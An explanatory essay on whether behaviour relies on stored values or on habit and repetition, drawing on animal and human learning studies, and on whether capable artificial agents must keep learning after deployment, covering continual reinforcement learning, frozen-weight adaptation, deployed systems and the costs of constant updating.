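The psychologist Edward Thorndike is famous for the law of effect, which states that animals repeat actions that lead to reward. As *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* recalls, he also proposed a law of exercise, on which people tend to repeat what they have done before regardless of reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, turn this older idea into a mathematical model. Each action has a habit strength, H. In its simplest form, the rule is

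H ← H + α(a − H)

where a is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others. The formula contains no reward.

Suppose a rat presses a lever 30 times and gets food worth 1 each time. In a habit model with a step size of 0.1, every press moves habit strength towards 1, whether or not food follows, so it rises from 0 to 0.96. A value learner with the same step size moves its estimate towards the reward, which is also 1, so the estimate rises by the same amount. The two models differ only when the food stops. Over ten more presses, the value estimate falls to 0.33, while habit strength rises to 0.985. Experiments in which animals mostly repeat rewarded actions therefore can't easily distinguish a habit from a value.

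Miller and colleagues tested their model in a computer simulation. Technology Networks' *Training the Brain to Form Good Habits Through Repetition* describes digital rodents that chose between two levers, one of which had a chance of bringing a reward. The researchers then swapped the levers. The model reproduced three features of habits: animals keep pressing a lever after the reward has lost its value, they keep pressing when it no longer makes a reward more likely, and they tend to repeat choices in general. This shows that values aren't needed to explain these features, but not that real animals do without them.

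Repetition alone also can't explain why a rat acquires a useful habit rather than a useless one. Something else must first make the rewarded action more frequent. In the model, a second system that takes rewards into account does this. Values may therefore explain how a habit began even if they play no part in keeping it going.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) varied how often people made a response separately from how valuable the response was. More frequent responses became stronger habits. This kind of habit had little relation to the usual measures of habit, which are based on value. The result supports a role for repetition in forming habits, but it also suggests that psychologists have used the word "habit" for more than one thing.

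Even an action that a signal triggers automatically may still depend on the value of its outcome. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a signal associated with an outcome prompts an action that earns it. The signal still had this effect after weak devaluation, such as letting participants eat their fill, but the effect was much smaller when the outcome was made thoroughly unattractive. An experiment that reduces an outcome's value only slightly may therefore make behaviour look more independent of value than it is.

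### Learning without value errors in mice

Coddington and colleagues studied an earlier stage of learning, when an animal meets a task for the first time. They gave thirsty mice sweetened water one second after the end of a half-second tone. The water came whatever the mouse did, but over about 800 trials the mice learned to collect it faster. They prepared for it, for instance by licking before it came, and reacted more quickly once it arrived.

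A REINFORCE-type model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a matched value-learning model, by about 253 units of log-likelihood, give or take 71. That comparison alone is limited, because a different value-learning model might have fitted better.

They therefore built a more detailed policy model and tested its account of dopamine. In this model, a performance error determines whether the mouse should change its behaviour and in which direction, and dopamine determines only how much the mouse learns from each trial. The model reproduced the different dopamine responses to expected and unexpected water without calculating a temporal-difference error, so the classic recordings are compatible with more than one theory.

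Differences between the mice also fitted this account. Those with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials ended up the slowest to collect it. The correlation between the initial response and the final delay was 0.81. If the dopamine response were the error that drives learning, we would expect larger responses to produce more learning.

In another experiment, the researchers followed a flash of light with artificial stimulation of dopamine neurons. They adjusted the stimulation to be about 1.4 times as strong as the natural response to unexpected water in ten mice, and about 5.5 times as strong in seven others. If dopamine signals an error in value, the light should acquire value in both groups and begin to cause a dopamine response itself. After five days, the light caused such a response only in the mice that received the stronger stimulation.

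The most direct test involved stimulating dopamine neurons as the water arrived, which roughly doubled their natural dopamine response. Five mice received the stimulation only on trials when they had licked in advance, and six only on trials when they hadn't. The first group learned to lick in advance less than the second, the opposite of what we would expect if extra dopamine strengthened whatever an animal had just done.

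The policy model predicts this. A mouse that licks in advance is already close to its best performance, so chance variations usually make the outcome slightly worse than expected. If the mouse learns more from these trials, it learns mostly from these worse outcomes. But four other mice did learn to lick more when the researchers gave them much stronger stimulation after advance licking. Coddington and colleagues point out that such strong stimulation is common in the field. Some of the earlier evidence that dopamine teaches values may therefore come from amounts of dopamine that the animals wouldn't normally experience.

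The groups were small, and the mice never had to choose between different goods, so the experiments reveal little about how animals make such choices. The model also includes a form of evaluation. Its performance error compares how quickly the mouse collects the water with how quickly it expected to, and this expectation comes from the policy's own output. Sripada's reply to policy-gradient models, that they use a scale of value while they learn, therefore applies in part. But this scale measures delay in collecting water, and the experiment doesn't show that it also covers food or safety. Coddington and colleagues don't rule out value learning elsewhere in the brain, and suggest that it could work in parallel with policy learning, as it did in AlphaGo.

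### Working memory and repetition in people

Experiments on people have usually seemed to support slow value learning, in which each outcome slightly changes a value estimate. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, argues that two other processes, habit and working memory, can produce the same behaviour. She analysed seven data sets from 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia.

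In the basic task, a person sees one picture at a time, presses one of three keys, and learns whether it was the one correct key for that picture. A block contains two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times. People make hardly any mistakes after the first few tries when there are two pictures, but improve gradually when there are six. The usual explanation was that people remember the answers when there are few pictures and rely on slow value learning when there are too many to remember.

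Collins tested this explanation by looking at people's mistakes. Suppose the first key is correct for a picture of a cat, and someone has wrongly pressed the second key three times and the third key once. A value learner will have lowered its estimate of the second key's value more than the third's, so its next mistake should tend to be the third key.

With few pictures, people avoided the mistakes they had already made. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that had blocks of that size. In two data sets, people learning many pictures became more likely, late in learning, to repeat the mistake they had made more often. They were still learning the correct keys, so a general increase in random responses can't explain the pattern.

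The model that fitted best combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, equally for correct and incorrect responses. This process is the repetition model of habits again, but with a separate habit for each picture. The same combination fitted best in a version of the task where the correct key earned positive feedback only 92 or 77 per cent of the time.

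The slow habit process would be useless alone, since it never learns which key is correct, but it can learn a good policy with help from memory. Suppose a person chooses between two options, relying on memory half of the time and habit the other half. Memory always leads to the better option, while habit starts at 50–50, so at first the person picks the better option 75 per cent of the time. As habit comes to match past choices, it also leads to that option 75 per cent of the time, which raises the overall rate to 87.5 per cent, and the rate keeps rising in this way. In Collins's simulations, a habit process with this kind of help looked much like a value learner.

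Collins found no evidence of standard incremental value learning, but her model still includes stored values. Its working memory learns with a step size of 1, so its estimate for a key is that key's last outcome. Because one response determines the whole return in this task, the memory that a key was correct is an estimate of the return. That memory also influences the next choice, so it meets the definition of a stored value, although it fades quickly and a person can hold only a few such memories at once.

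A model with all three processes, working memory, habit and value learning, fitted less well but could reproduce the main pattern of mistakes. She therefore accepts that slow value learning might exist in the brain and have more effect in other tasks.

### Values computed from richer memories

In a larger study, *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested whether any model that gradually updates one number per option could predict people's choices. They collected 617,871 choices from 862 people. On each trial, a person chose among four options and received between 1 and 100 points. The points available from each option drifted over time, so people had to keep track of changes.

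The researchers began with the best conventional model they could find. It updated the value of the chosen option by a fraction of the prediction error, let the other values fade towards a starting point, and included a tendency to repeat or switch choices. They then replaced its formulas with neural networks, step by step. They tested how well each version predicted the choices of people it hadn't been fitted to, a task where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

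| Model | Information used to update a value | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional model | Latest reward and the option's old value | 60.6% |
| Same structure, flexible update rule | Latest reward and the option's old value | 60.8% |
| Flexible model with context | Latest reward and the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Flexible model with memory | Latest reward and a learned memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
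| Unrestricted recurrent network | No separate values required | 68.3% |

The conventional model's main problem was that it lost too much information by reducing the past to one number per option. Replacing its formula with a flexible update rule barely helped. When the models played the game themselves, the one with memory also tended to repeat a choice after its reward had risen over the last two trials, as people did, whereas the conventional model showed the opposite pattern.

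The model with memory still calculates a value for each option and uses it to choose. It maps the latest reward onto a new value instead of correcting an earlier estimate, and its memory of earlier rewards determines how. The same number of points can therefore produce very different values at different times. Eckstein and colleagues reject a particular way of learning values, but their model is no evidence that people choose without values.

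This model has separate values built into it, but the unrestricted network predicted choices equally well without them, so the model's accuracy doesn't prove that people have values either.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* analyses the same game and reaches a similar conclusion about memory. In a simplified version of a program that an AI system found, the latest reward replaces the old value of the chosen option. If the old value is 50 and the reward is 80, the new value is 80, whereas a conventional learner with a step size of 0.5 would raise it only to 65. The values of the unchosen options still drift gradually towards the average of recent rewards.

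Sripada argues that value-free approaches have trouble with some key data. He cites in support a 2024 paper by Babak Hemmatian and colleagues, *The utilitarian brain: Moving beyond the Free Energy Principle*. That principle is the basis of active inference, so the argument applies to theories that replace reward with prediction. It doesn't rebut the evidence for habits, policy learning or working memory, which came from different models and tasks.

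Sripada's other argument is that value-based learning models succeed in many areas, from attention to the control of thought. Collins's simulations weaken this argument, because a mixture of memory and habit can look like a value learner unless the task separates them. Sripada acknowledges that researchers have offered other explanations in some of these areas and that the evidence is still disputed.

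### A value for every thought

The proposal that comes closest to giving everything in the mind a value is Steven Byrnes's theory of valence. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, set it out in a series of essays that began in 2023. He uses "valence" for a single number that the brain assigns to whatever a person is thinking. If the number is positive, the person keeps the thought and carries out any action that is part of it. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another.

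Suppose someone lying in bed thinks of getting up. If the thought has a positive valence, perhaps because it includes breakfast, the person gets up. If it has a negative valence because it includes the cold floor, another thought replaces it, such as staying in bed for ten more minutes. On Byrnes's account, the brain learns from experience to estimate these valences, but older parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus, can override the estimate, for example when the person is in pain. He distinguishes valence in this sense from how pleasant the thought feels.

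This theory would explain how the brain can evaluate plans it has never carried out, which a table of values for familiar actions can't do. It also fits the behaviour of the rats that stopped pressing for bad sugar, if the thought of pressing brings the sugar to mind. The evidence for prediction errors and value-related activity supports parts of it. But none of these experiments measured a number for each thought or showed that the number's sign determines whether the thought lasts, so that part of the theory is conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to identify such a signal, raise or lower it without changing what the person was thinking about, and observe whether the thought's duration changed.

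Even if Byrnes is right, the brain wouldn't have a value for every sensation, because valence would belong to a whole thought and most sensory input never becomes part of one. For example, a person reading a book may not notice the pressure of the chair for an hour.

Amitai Shenhav, who helped develop the repetition model of habits, has since proposed the affective gradient hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the mind continually represents possible future states and how each would make the person feel. These feelings form something like a slope, and motivated behaviour consists of moving towards the states that would feel better. Shenhav proposes that feeling is the only kind of value that drives action, whereas many theories treat value and feeling as separate things that influence each other.

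This hypothesis goes further than Sripada, who defines value by its role in decisions, and Byrnes, who separates valence from pleasure. It proposes reinterpreting existing findings, and to test it, experiments would have to separate expected feelings from expected rewards. For instance, it predicts that when two options offer the same reward, a person will favour the one they expect to feel better. The hypothesis is about motivated behaviour, so it can be true even if some habits run without any assessment of the future.

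### Which behaviours appear to use values

People seem to choose between looking ahead and relying on a routine partly by the value they assign to each strategy, weighing its expected benefit against the effort it takes. Sripada describes experiments by Wouter Kool and colleagues in which people could plan their choices or use a simpler strategy that took less effort. People planned more when the stakes were higher, but only in tasks where planning actually earned them more. A simple rule such as "plan when the prize is large" wouldn't produce this pattern. Sripada doesn't consider the evidence decisive, however.

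The case for stored values is strongest when an animal or person acts on knowledge of an outcome whose worth has changed, as Adams's less practised rats did. The rats needed an up-to-date evaluation of the sugar, but they could have worked out the value of pressing when they needed it, from what they knew about levers and sugar. People who track a few options over a short time also seem to use evaluations, which they may base on recent memories instead of long-run averages. Choices between very different goods probably involve a shared scale at least some of the time, but current recordings don't show that such a scale stays fixed when the alternatives change.

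The case that internal values guide behaviour is much weaker for well-practised actions. Repetition can sustain these actions without any estimate of future reward, even if a value caused the first few repetitions. Early learning of a simple skill, such as collecting water quickly, may also depend more on direct changes to the policy than on values. Dopamine may change the brain's estimates of the values of states, set how fast the brain learns, or do both in different circumstances.

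## Whether a capable agent must keep adjusting its behaviour

Animals learn throughout their lives, but engineers usually stop training an artificial learner before they put it to use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give some well-known examples of learners whose policies were held fixed in use: the backgammon program TD-Gammon; AlphaGo in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol; OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2; and controllers for high-altitude balloons and fusion reactors.

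Like the chess program that has finished training, these systems count against the claim that every capable agent keeps learning. Behdin and colleagues, who want more systems to learn in use, reply that the tasks made it unusually easy to succeed without further learning. Each environment stayed the same or was easy to simulate, or the system worked for too short a time for much to change. Succeeding without further learning is harder for agents that work for a long time in a changing world.

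### Reacting, remembering and changing parameters

"Adjusting its behaviour" can mean several things, and an agent may do one without the others.

| | What experience changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting | Only the current input | A thermostat turns on the heating when the room cools |
| Adapting through memory | Stored information that a fixed rule uses | A language model follows a correction from earlier in the conversation |
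| Changing parameters | The rule itself | REINFORCE raises the preference for pressing after food |

Reacting alone doesn't satisfy the claim, and most of the disagreement is over whether adapting through memory does.

### When learning can stop

Much of reinforcement learning theory concerns environments where an agent can finish learning. If there are finitely many states, the probabilities and rewards never change, and the agent can see which state it is in, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives this result as one reason learning is habitually treated as a search for a solution. In the lever box, an agent that always presses can gain nothing from further updates. Behdin and colleagues accept that this also happens in less trivial cases. One checkers program has provably solved the game, so more learning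 couldn't improve its results.

Endless adjustment can even do harm in an unchanging world. Suppose two levers give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and at every step the agent sees what reward each would have given. If it updates its estimates forever with a step size of 0.1, they keep fluctuating around the true values with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The agent then ranks the levers wrongly roughly a quarter of the time, however long it runs. An agent that averages everything it has seen gives each new result less weight than the last, and eventually stops ranking the levers wrongly.

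### Two arms that swap

A capable agent does have to keep adjusting its behaviour when the levers' rewards change. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the rewards swap with probability 0.01 at each step. The agent can detect a swap only from the rewards it receives.

An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that always picks the same arm, averages 0.5, because in the long run each arm is the good one half of the time. An agent that learns with ever smaller steps also struggles, because with a step size of 0.001 it needs about 700 steps to close half the gap between an old estimate and a new payoff, and the arms swap every 100 steps on average. Q-learning's guarantee of finding the correct values requires a shrinking step size, which would make it too slow here.

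An engineer could correct a fixed agent by retraining it from time to time. Suppose that at each visit the engineer sees which arm has just given a reward and sets the agent to choose that arm until the next visit.

| Steps between visits | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 |
| No further visits | 0.5 |

The agent can match the top row without an engineer if it repeats its last choice after a win and switches arms after a loss. After a win, the same arm wins again unless the arms have just swapped, so repeating wins with probability 0.99. After a loss, the other arm was the good one, so switching wins with the same probability. Swaps are unpredictable, so no agent can average more than 0.99.

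This agent doesn't estimate what either arm is worth. It only has to store which arm to choose next and change that after a loss. An observer couldn't tell from its choices that it has no estimates, because an agent that stored the latest reward from each arm, chose the arm with the higher reward, and switched when the two were equal would behave identically.

The rule never changes, but one could also call the stored word a policy, "always left" or "always right", which the agent revises after every loss. It is therefore correct to say either that the agent follows a fixed rule or that it never stops learning.

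Whether the environment changes also depends partly on how it is described. If a lamp above each arm showed whether that arm was about to give a reward, an agent could follow the lamps forever and average 1. Even without lamps, the probability of a swap stays constant, but a hidden part of the state changes, and the agent uses its last result to track it. Behdin and colleagues cite a similar 2007 result by Richard Sutton and others, in which an agent that kept tracking did better than one that converged, in a stationary environment whose full state the agent couldn't observe.

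### A definition of never stopping

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies continual problems by the scope of the changes in the environment and by what drives them. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) instead defines them by how agents behave. Informally, a problem is continual if the best agents for it never stop learning.

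The formal definition starts with a set of simple agents, called a basis, which might contain every possible setting of the weights in a particular neural network. Any other agent can be described as switching between members of the basis as its history grows. An agent stops learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like a single member of the basis forever. The problem is continual, relative to that basis, if all of the best agents keep switching.

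If the basis contains only "always left" and "always right", the swapping arms are a continual problem, and the agent that switches after a loss is a continual learner. If we add that agent's own rule to the basis, the problem stops being continual, because one of the best agents now matches a single member of the basis from the start. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from one special case, every continual problem has another basis under which it is not continual.

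They also prove that infinitely many bases fit any agent, and claim only that an agent behaves *as if* it were searching through one. Endless learning in this sense resembles an as-if value, since an observer can attribute it to an agent without knowing how the agent works. Even with the basis fixed, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever stop searching.

Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that this makes the definition empty. They answer that in practice engineers can't choose any basis they like. Engineers have to pick a network they have the resources to build and a method of training it, and these choices determine what counts as settling. This is a good answer for someone designing a particular system, but it doesn't show that agents in general must keep learning forever. An agent with more memory, or a richer set of fixed rules, may be able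 to stop learning where a simpler one can't.

The same limitation affects the experiment by Abel and colleagues, which is a larger version of the swapping arms. An agent moved around a grid whose walls and rewards followed one of ten hidden layouts. At each step, the layout changed with probability 0.001. One Q-learner kept a step size of 0.1, while another shrank its step size towards zero. Over 250 runs, the learner with the constant step size earned more reward on average, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

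Both agents chose their actions from the current observation alone, which didn't reveal the layout. An agent with memory could have worked out the active layout from its recent rewards and collisions, then followed a route it had learned for that layout. Its behaviour would have kept adapting while its parameters stayed fixed. The experiment is good evidence against converging to one memoryless policy, but it doesn't test whether parameters have to keep changing.

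### Worlds bigger than the agent

To show that a capable agent must keep adjusting its behaviour, one needs a reason why no agent could have a finished solution. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* doesn't give one. It proposes that researchers study learning as adaptation as well as the discovery of a solution. That proposal requires only that some problems have no solution an agent can find, and the paper leaves open how to measure progress on them.

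Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis is that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, according to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a summary of a talk by Javed. The agent then can't represent the best values or the best policy, even with unlimited data. Javed concludes that algorithms that learn continually and need little computation are a promising approach.

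But limited memory alone doesn't make continual learning useful. Suppose a building has 100 rooms, each with two levers. In every room, one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. An agent can remember only ten of the rooms.

If a new room comes up at random at each step, the agent may as well learn any ten rooms and then stop learning. It knows the answer a tenth of the time and guesses otherwise, for an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Replacing old rooms with new ones wouldn't help, because a recent room is no more likely to come up next than an old one.

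If the agent instead spends 1,000 steps in each room before moving on, it should learn the room it is in and overwrite its memory of an old one. It guesses once and is then right until it leaves, so it averages more than 0.999. Continual learning helps here, even though no lever in the building ever changes, because the world is too big to remember and the present is a good guide to the near future. The hypothesis depends on both premises. The second is true of much of life, since the street outside is usually the same street as a minute ago.

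However, the repeat-after-a-win rule would do just as well in these long visits without changing any parameters. An agent has to store something new in each room, but the argument from size doesn't show where it should store it.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that an agent with limited capacity in a big world should aim to keep its average error low over an endless run. Under this objective, being right about the part of the world the agent is in now counts for more than eventually being right about all of it.

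Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger!* that building a bigger agent can't get around the big world hypothesis, because an agent is part of its world and so always smaller than it. They model the agent as a small pattern inside a large computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, where each square on an endless grid turns black or white depending on its eight neighbours. Any such agent has a finite internal state, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce.

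They prove that an agent in this position does worse if it stops learning. But the theorem applies to an unusual goal, called interactivity, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In practice they measure it by comparing two predictors of what the agent will do and observe next:

interactivity ≈ error of a predictor frozen now − error of a predictor that keeps learning

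Interactivity is the frozen predictor's accumulated error minus the learning predictor's, so errors of 5 and 2 give an interactivity of 3. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are the same and interactivity is 0. An agent with interactivity as its goal therefore has to keep learning, because the goal is to benefit from learning. But an agent that only needs food could have nothing left to learn about its lever, even if it is a tiny part of an enormous world. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn behaviour that earns ordinary reward, but this would show only that interactivity is useful, not necessary.

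David Silver, who also co-wrote the reward-is-enough hypothesis, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that data people have already produced can't contain new theorems and scientific discoveries. They expect the strongest future agents to operate in long streams of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant, for example, might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and change its advice based on what worked. Their argument depends more on the limits of human records than on the limits of the agent.

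"Welcome to the Era of Experience" illustrates the danger of relying on old data with an agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by appealing to spirits. An agent trained on human thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get beyond the ideas of its time, such an agent would have to make predictions, test them and correct itself.

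The example is persuasive about research, where the task is to find out something new, but it matters less for an agent that controls a lift. Silver and Sutton also don't require the agent to make the correction by changing its weights. In a footnote, they count adaptation "by any means", including adapting to feedback in the agent's input.

### Adapting with frozen weights

Researchers can train an agent to adapt through memory. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, and it works on two timescales:

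1. The agent is a network with memory, and its input includes its last action and last reward.
2. Engineers train it on many related tasks. In each one, it has to find out what pays.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the weights slowly, in favour of whatever helps the agent to do well across all the tasks.
4. The engineers freeze the weights and give the agent a new task. Its memory now does the learning.

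If the tasks are pairs of swapping arms, the weights could implement the repeat-after-a-win rule. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, on similar tasks. The networks still learned which options were rewarded when their weights were frozen, and they learned faster when the rewards were more volatile, as people do. Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex works in a similar way: dopamine slowly trains a network, which then learns quickly through its activity alone.

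Algorithm distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network to imitate how other agents learn. They recorded the histories of reinforcement learners as they improved at many tasks, and trained the network to predict each next action from the history so far. To predict well, the network had to capture how the learners improved, so the histories had to be long enough to show that improvement. On new tasks, the network then improved from trial to trial without any change to its weights.

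The approach has since worked in much more complex settings. In 2023, a DeepMind team described another agent with frozen weights that adapted to unfamiliar problems in a simulated three-dimensional world about as quickly as people did. Llama 3 also adapted with frozen weights in its two-choice game.

These agents show that adapting to reward doesn't require changing parameters. How far they can adapt depends on what their training prepared them for. With a swap probability of p, the repeat-after-a-win rule averages 1 − p. At p = 0.01 it averages 0.99, the best possible score. At p = 0.99, when the arms swap almost every time, it averages 0.01, because the agent keeps returning to the arm that has just stopped giving reward. An agent that did the opposite would average 0.99.

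An agent could handle both cases by counting its recent wins and reversing its rule when they fell below half. This is also a fixed rule, though it needs slightly more memory, and training on both kinds of arms could produce it. More memory and more varied training can cover other kinds of change in the same way, but someone has to include those changes in the training, or changes similar enough for the agent to generalise. Silver and colleagues' argument about the many lives an early human might have led is strongest on this point.

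Behdin and colleagues accept that adapting through an input of past experience can in principle count as continual learning. They doubt whether an input of limited length allows enough exploration, or lets the agent assign credit for rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. An agent with frozen weights can't connect an action to its reward if the input is too short to include both. A learner that changes its weights has a similar problem once its eligibility traces have faded.

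Robot policies trained in simulation often fail on real machines, because simulators get friction, weight and delays slightly wrong and real joints wear out. Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A fixed policy eventually failed, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

A frozen network with memory, trained on pendulums with varying amounts of rust, would be a stronger alternative. OpenAI used this approach in 2019 for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. The engineers varied the simulated physics widely during training, and the network showed signs of adjusting to whatever physics it met. Behdin and colleagues object that such methods still try to handle every mismatch between training and the real world before the robot starts work. They would fail if wear went beyond the range covered in training.

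### What deployed systems do

Most language models in use do not update their weights as they work. In June 2026, Behdin and colleagues wrote that providers usually train models on fixed data sets and release new ones every few months.

The company's series of models may still learn from experience, for instance if engineers train each model on records of the previous one's conversations. Performance would then slip until the next release, as in the example of the engineer's visits to the swapping arms. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a learning rule, but they distinguish retraining that an agent triggers itself from retraining that people decide on. By this standard, the company and its models together may be a continual learner even though no single model is one.

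Memory features narrow the gap without changing the weights. Software saves notes from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to later inputs, so a model's answer in June can take into account that a user disliked its advice in March. Before these features, as Silver and Sutton point out, little or nothing carried over between conversations. A note helps only if the software retrieves it and the model can already use it. Notes can record that a user prefers short answers, but they are a poor way to store a skill that takes thousands of attempts to learn.

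Test-time training changes some of a model's parameters while it works on a particular problem, and need not involve reward. Typically, the model trains briefly on the worked examples that come with a puzzle, answers, and then discards the changes. Learning that lasts, acquired while a model is in use, is a more distant goal. In *"RL in Big Worlds" Workshop @RLC2026*, an announcement for a research meeting in August 2026, Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues still only hope to enable learning at test time one day.

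Some narrower products do learn from reward almost continuously. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it with a policy-gradient method, and the reward for each suggestion depends on how the programmer responds. According to Behdin and colleagues, the developers need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a model and collect the data for the next update.

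The training method partly explains this pace. A policy-gradient update needs results from the current policy, so yesterday's data are out of date. A different algorithm might work with slower updates even if programmers' habits changed just as fast.

The developers reported 21 per cent fewer suggestions and a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer bad ones. Behdin and colleagues present this as a benefit of continual learning. But training once on programmers' responses might have produced much of the same improvement. Testing this would require a comparison with a copy frozen after that training.

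The ride-hailing company Lyft has used a learner that updates its estimates of value as it assigns drivers to passengers. Each assignment moves a driver, which changes the matches available next, and demand shifts with the hour, the season and events such as concerts. One policy could in principle cover every arrangement of drivers and every event in the city, but it would be too large for anyone to train, which is an example of the big world hypothesis. Lyft attributed more than $30 million a year in extra revenue to the system. It tested the system by switching between policies in live use, which gives stronger evidence than comparing sales before and after a launch.

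Behdin and colleagues' argument for continued learning covers only deployed agents that can't reach the best policy with the resources they have and that still receive a trustworthy reward in use. In a factory, a robot vacuum cleaner can have sensors to grade everything it does, but in a home it gets little feedback. If a worn-out sensor reports clean floors as dirty, an agent that learns from it will get worse.

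### The costs of constant updating

An agent that changes its parameters to fit new experience can damage what it learned from old experience. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose an agent estimates the reward for pressing by adding a shared number to a number for the colour of the box. All the numbers start at 0, and each update splits the correction equally between the two numbers the agent just used.

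| | Shared | Red | Green | Estimate for red box | Estimate for green box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training in a red box that pays 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After training in a green box that pays 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The estimate for the red box has dropped by a quarter, although the agent hasn't seen that box again. The shared number is useful because it lets the agent guess about new boxes, but it also means that new learning can change old estimates. If the agent mixed some remembered red trials into its green training, it could find numbers that fit both. Rehearsing old trials takes memory and computing time, and an agent in a very big world can't rehearse everything.

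Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which the agent becomes worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers what it learned before. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The later tasks weren't harder, so accuracy fell because the networks had become worse at learning.

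One cause of the decline is that units in common networks can stop learning. A widely used kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs 0 whenever its total input is negative, and it then passes back no signal for changing its weights. If training makes a unit's total input negative for all the data the network receives, the unit stops contributing and learning. A network that trains for long enough can accumulate many such units. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random weights.

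Lewandowski and colleagues found a related failure in 2025. Their agent observed only its own actions, and had to keep behaving in ways that a predictor could follow only if it kept learning. A deep network with ReLU units soon failed and produced actions with no predictable structure. A deep network without nonlinear units kept succeeding, with actions that rose and fell in slowly changing waves, and it did even better with more layers.

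Removing the nonlinear units is a limited remedy because a network without them, however many layers it has, can calculate only a linear function of its input at any one moment. A linear policy was enough in this experiment, but recognising a face or a board position requires a nonlinear function, so engineers can't simply replace nonlinear networks with linear ones.

The method of updating also matters. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that Adam and RMSProp, two standard methods for scaling a network's updates, adapt their step sizes badly even in a simple continual problem. They recommend testing methods that learn the step size from experience, so that it can grow again when the world changes. But Lewandowski and colleagues tried several methods in their own task and found that RMSProp gave the best balance of performance and stability.

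Constant updating also makes an agent harder to check. Engineers can test a frozen policy for as long as they like, then release the policy they tested. If a system like Cursor Tab changed every 1.5 to 2 hours around the clock, it would go through 12 to 16 versions a day, and a week of tests on one version would finish long after that version had been replaced. Lyft's engineers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

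Behdin and colleagues answer that a frozen policy is also unsafe if conditions change from those it was tested in. They advise engineers to monitor a learning system continuously, to disturb its rewards and observations deliberately before release, and to keep a fixed policy ready in case the learner misbehaves. The fixed policy has to be good enough to take over, at least for a while.
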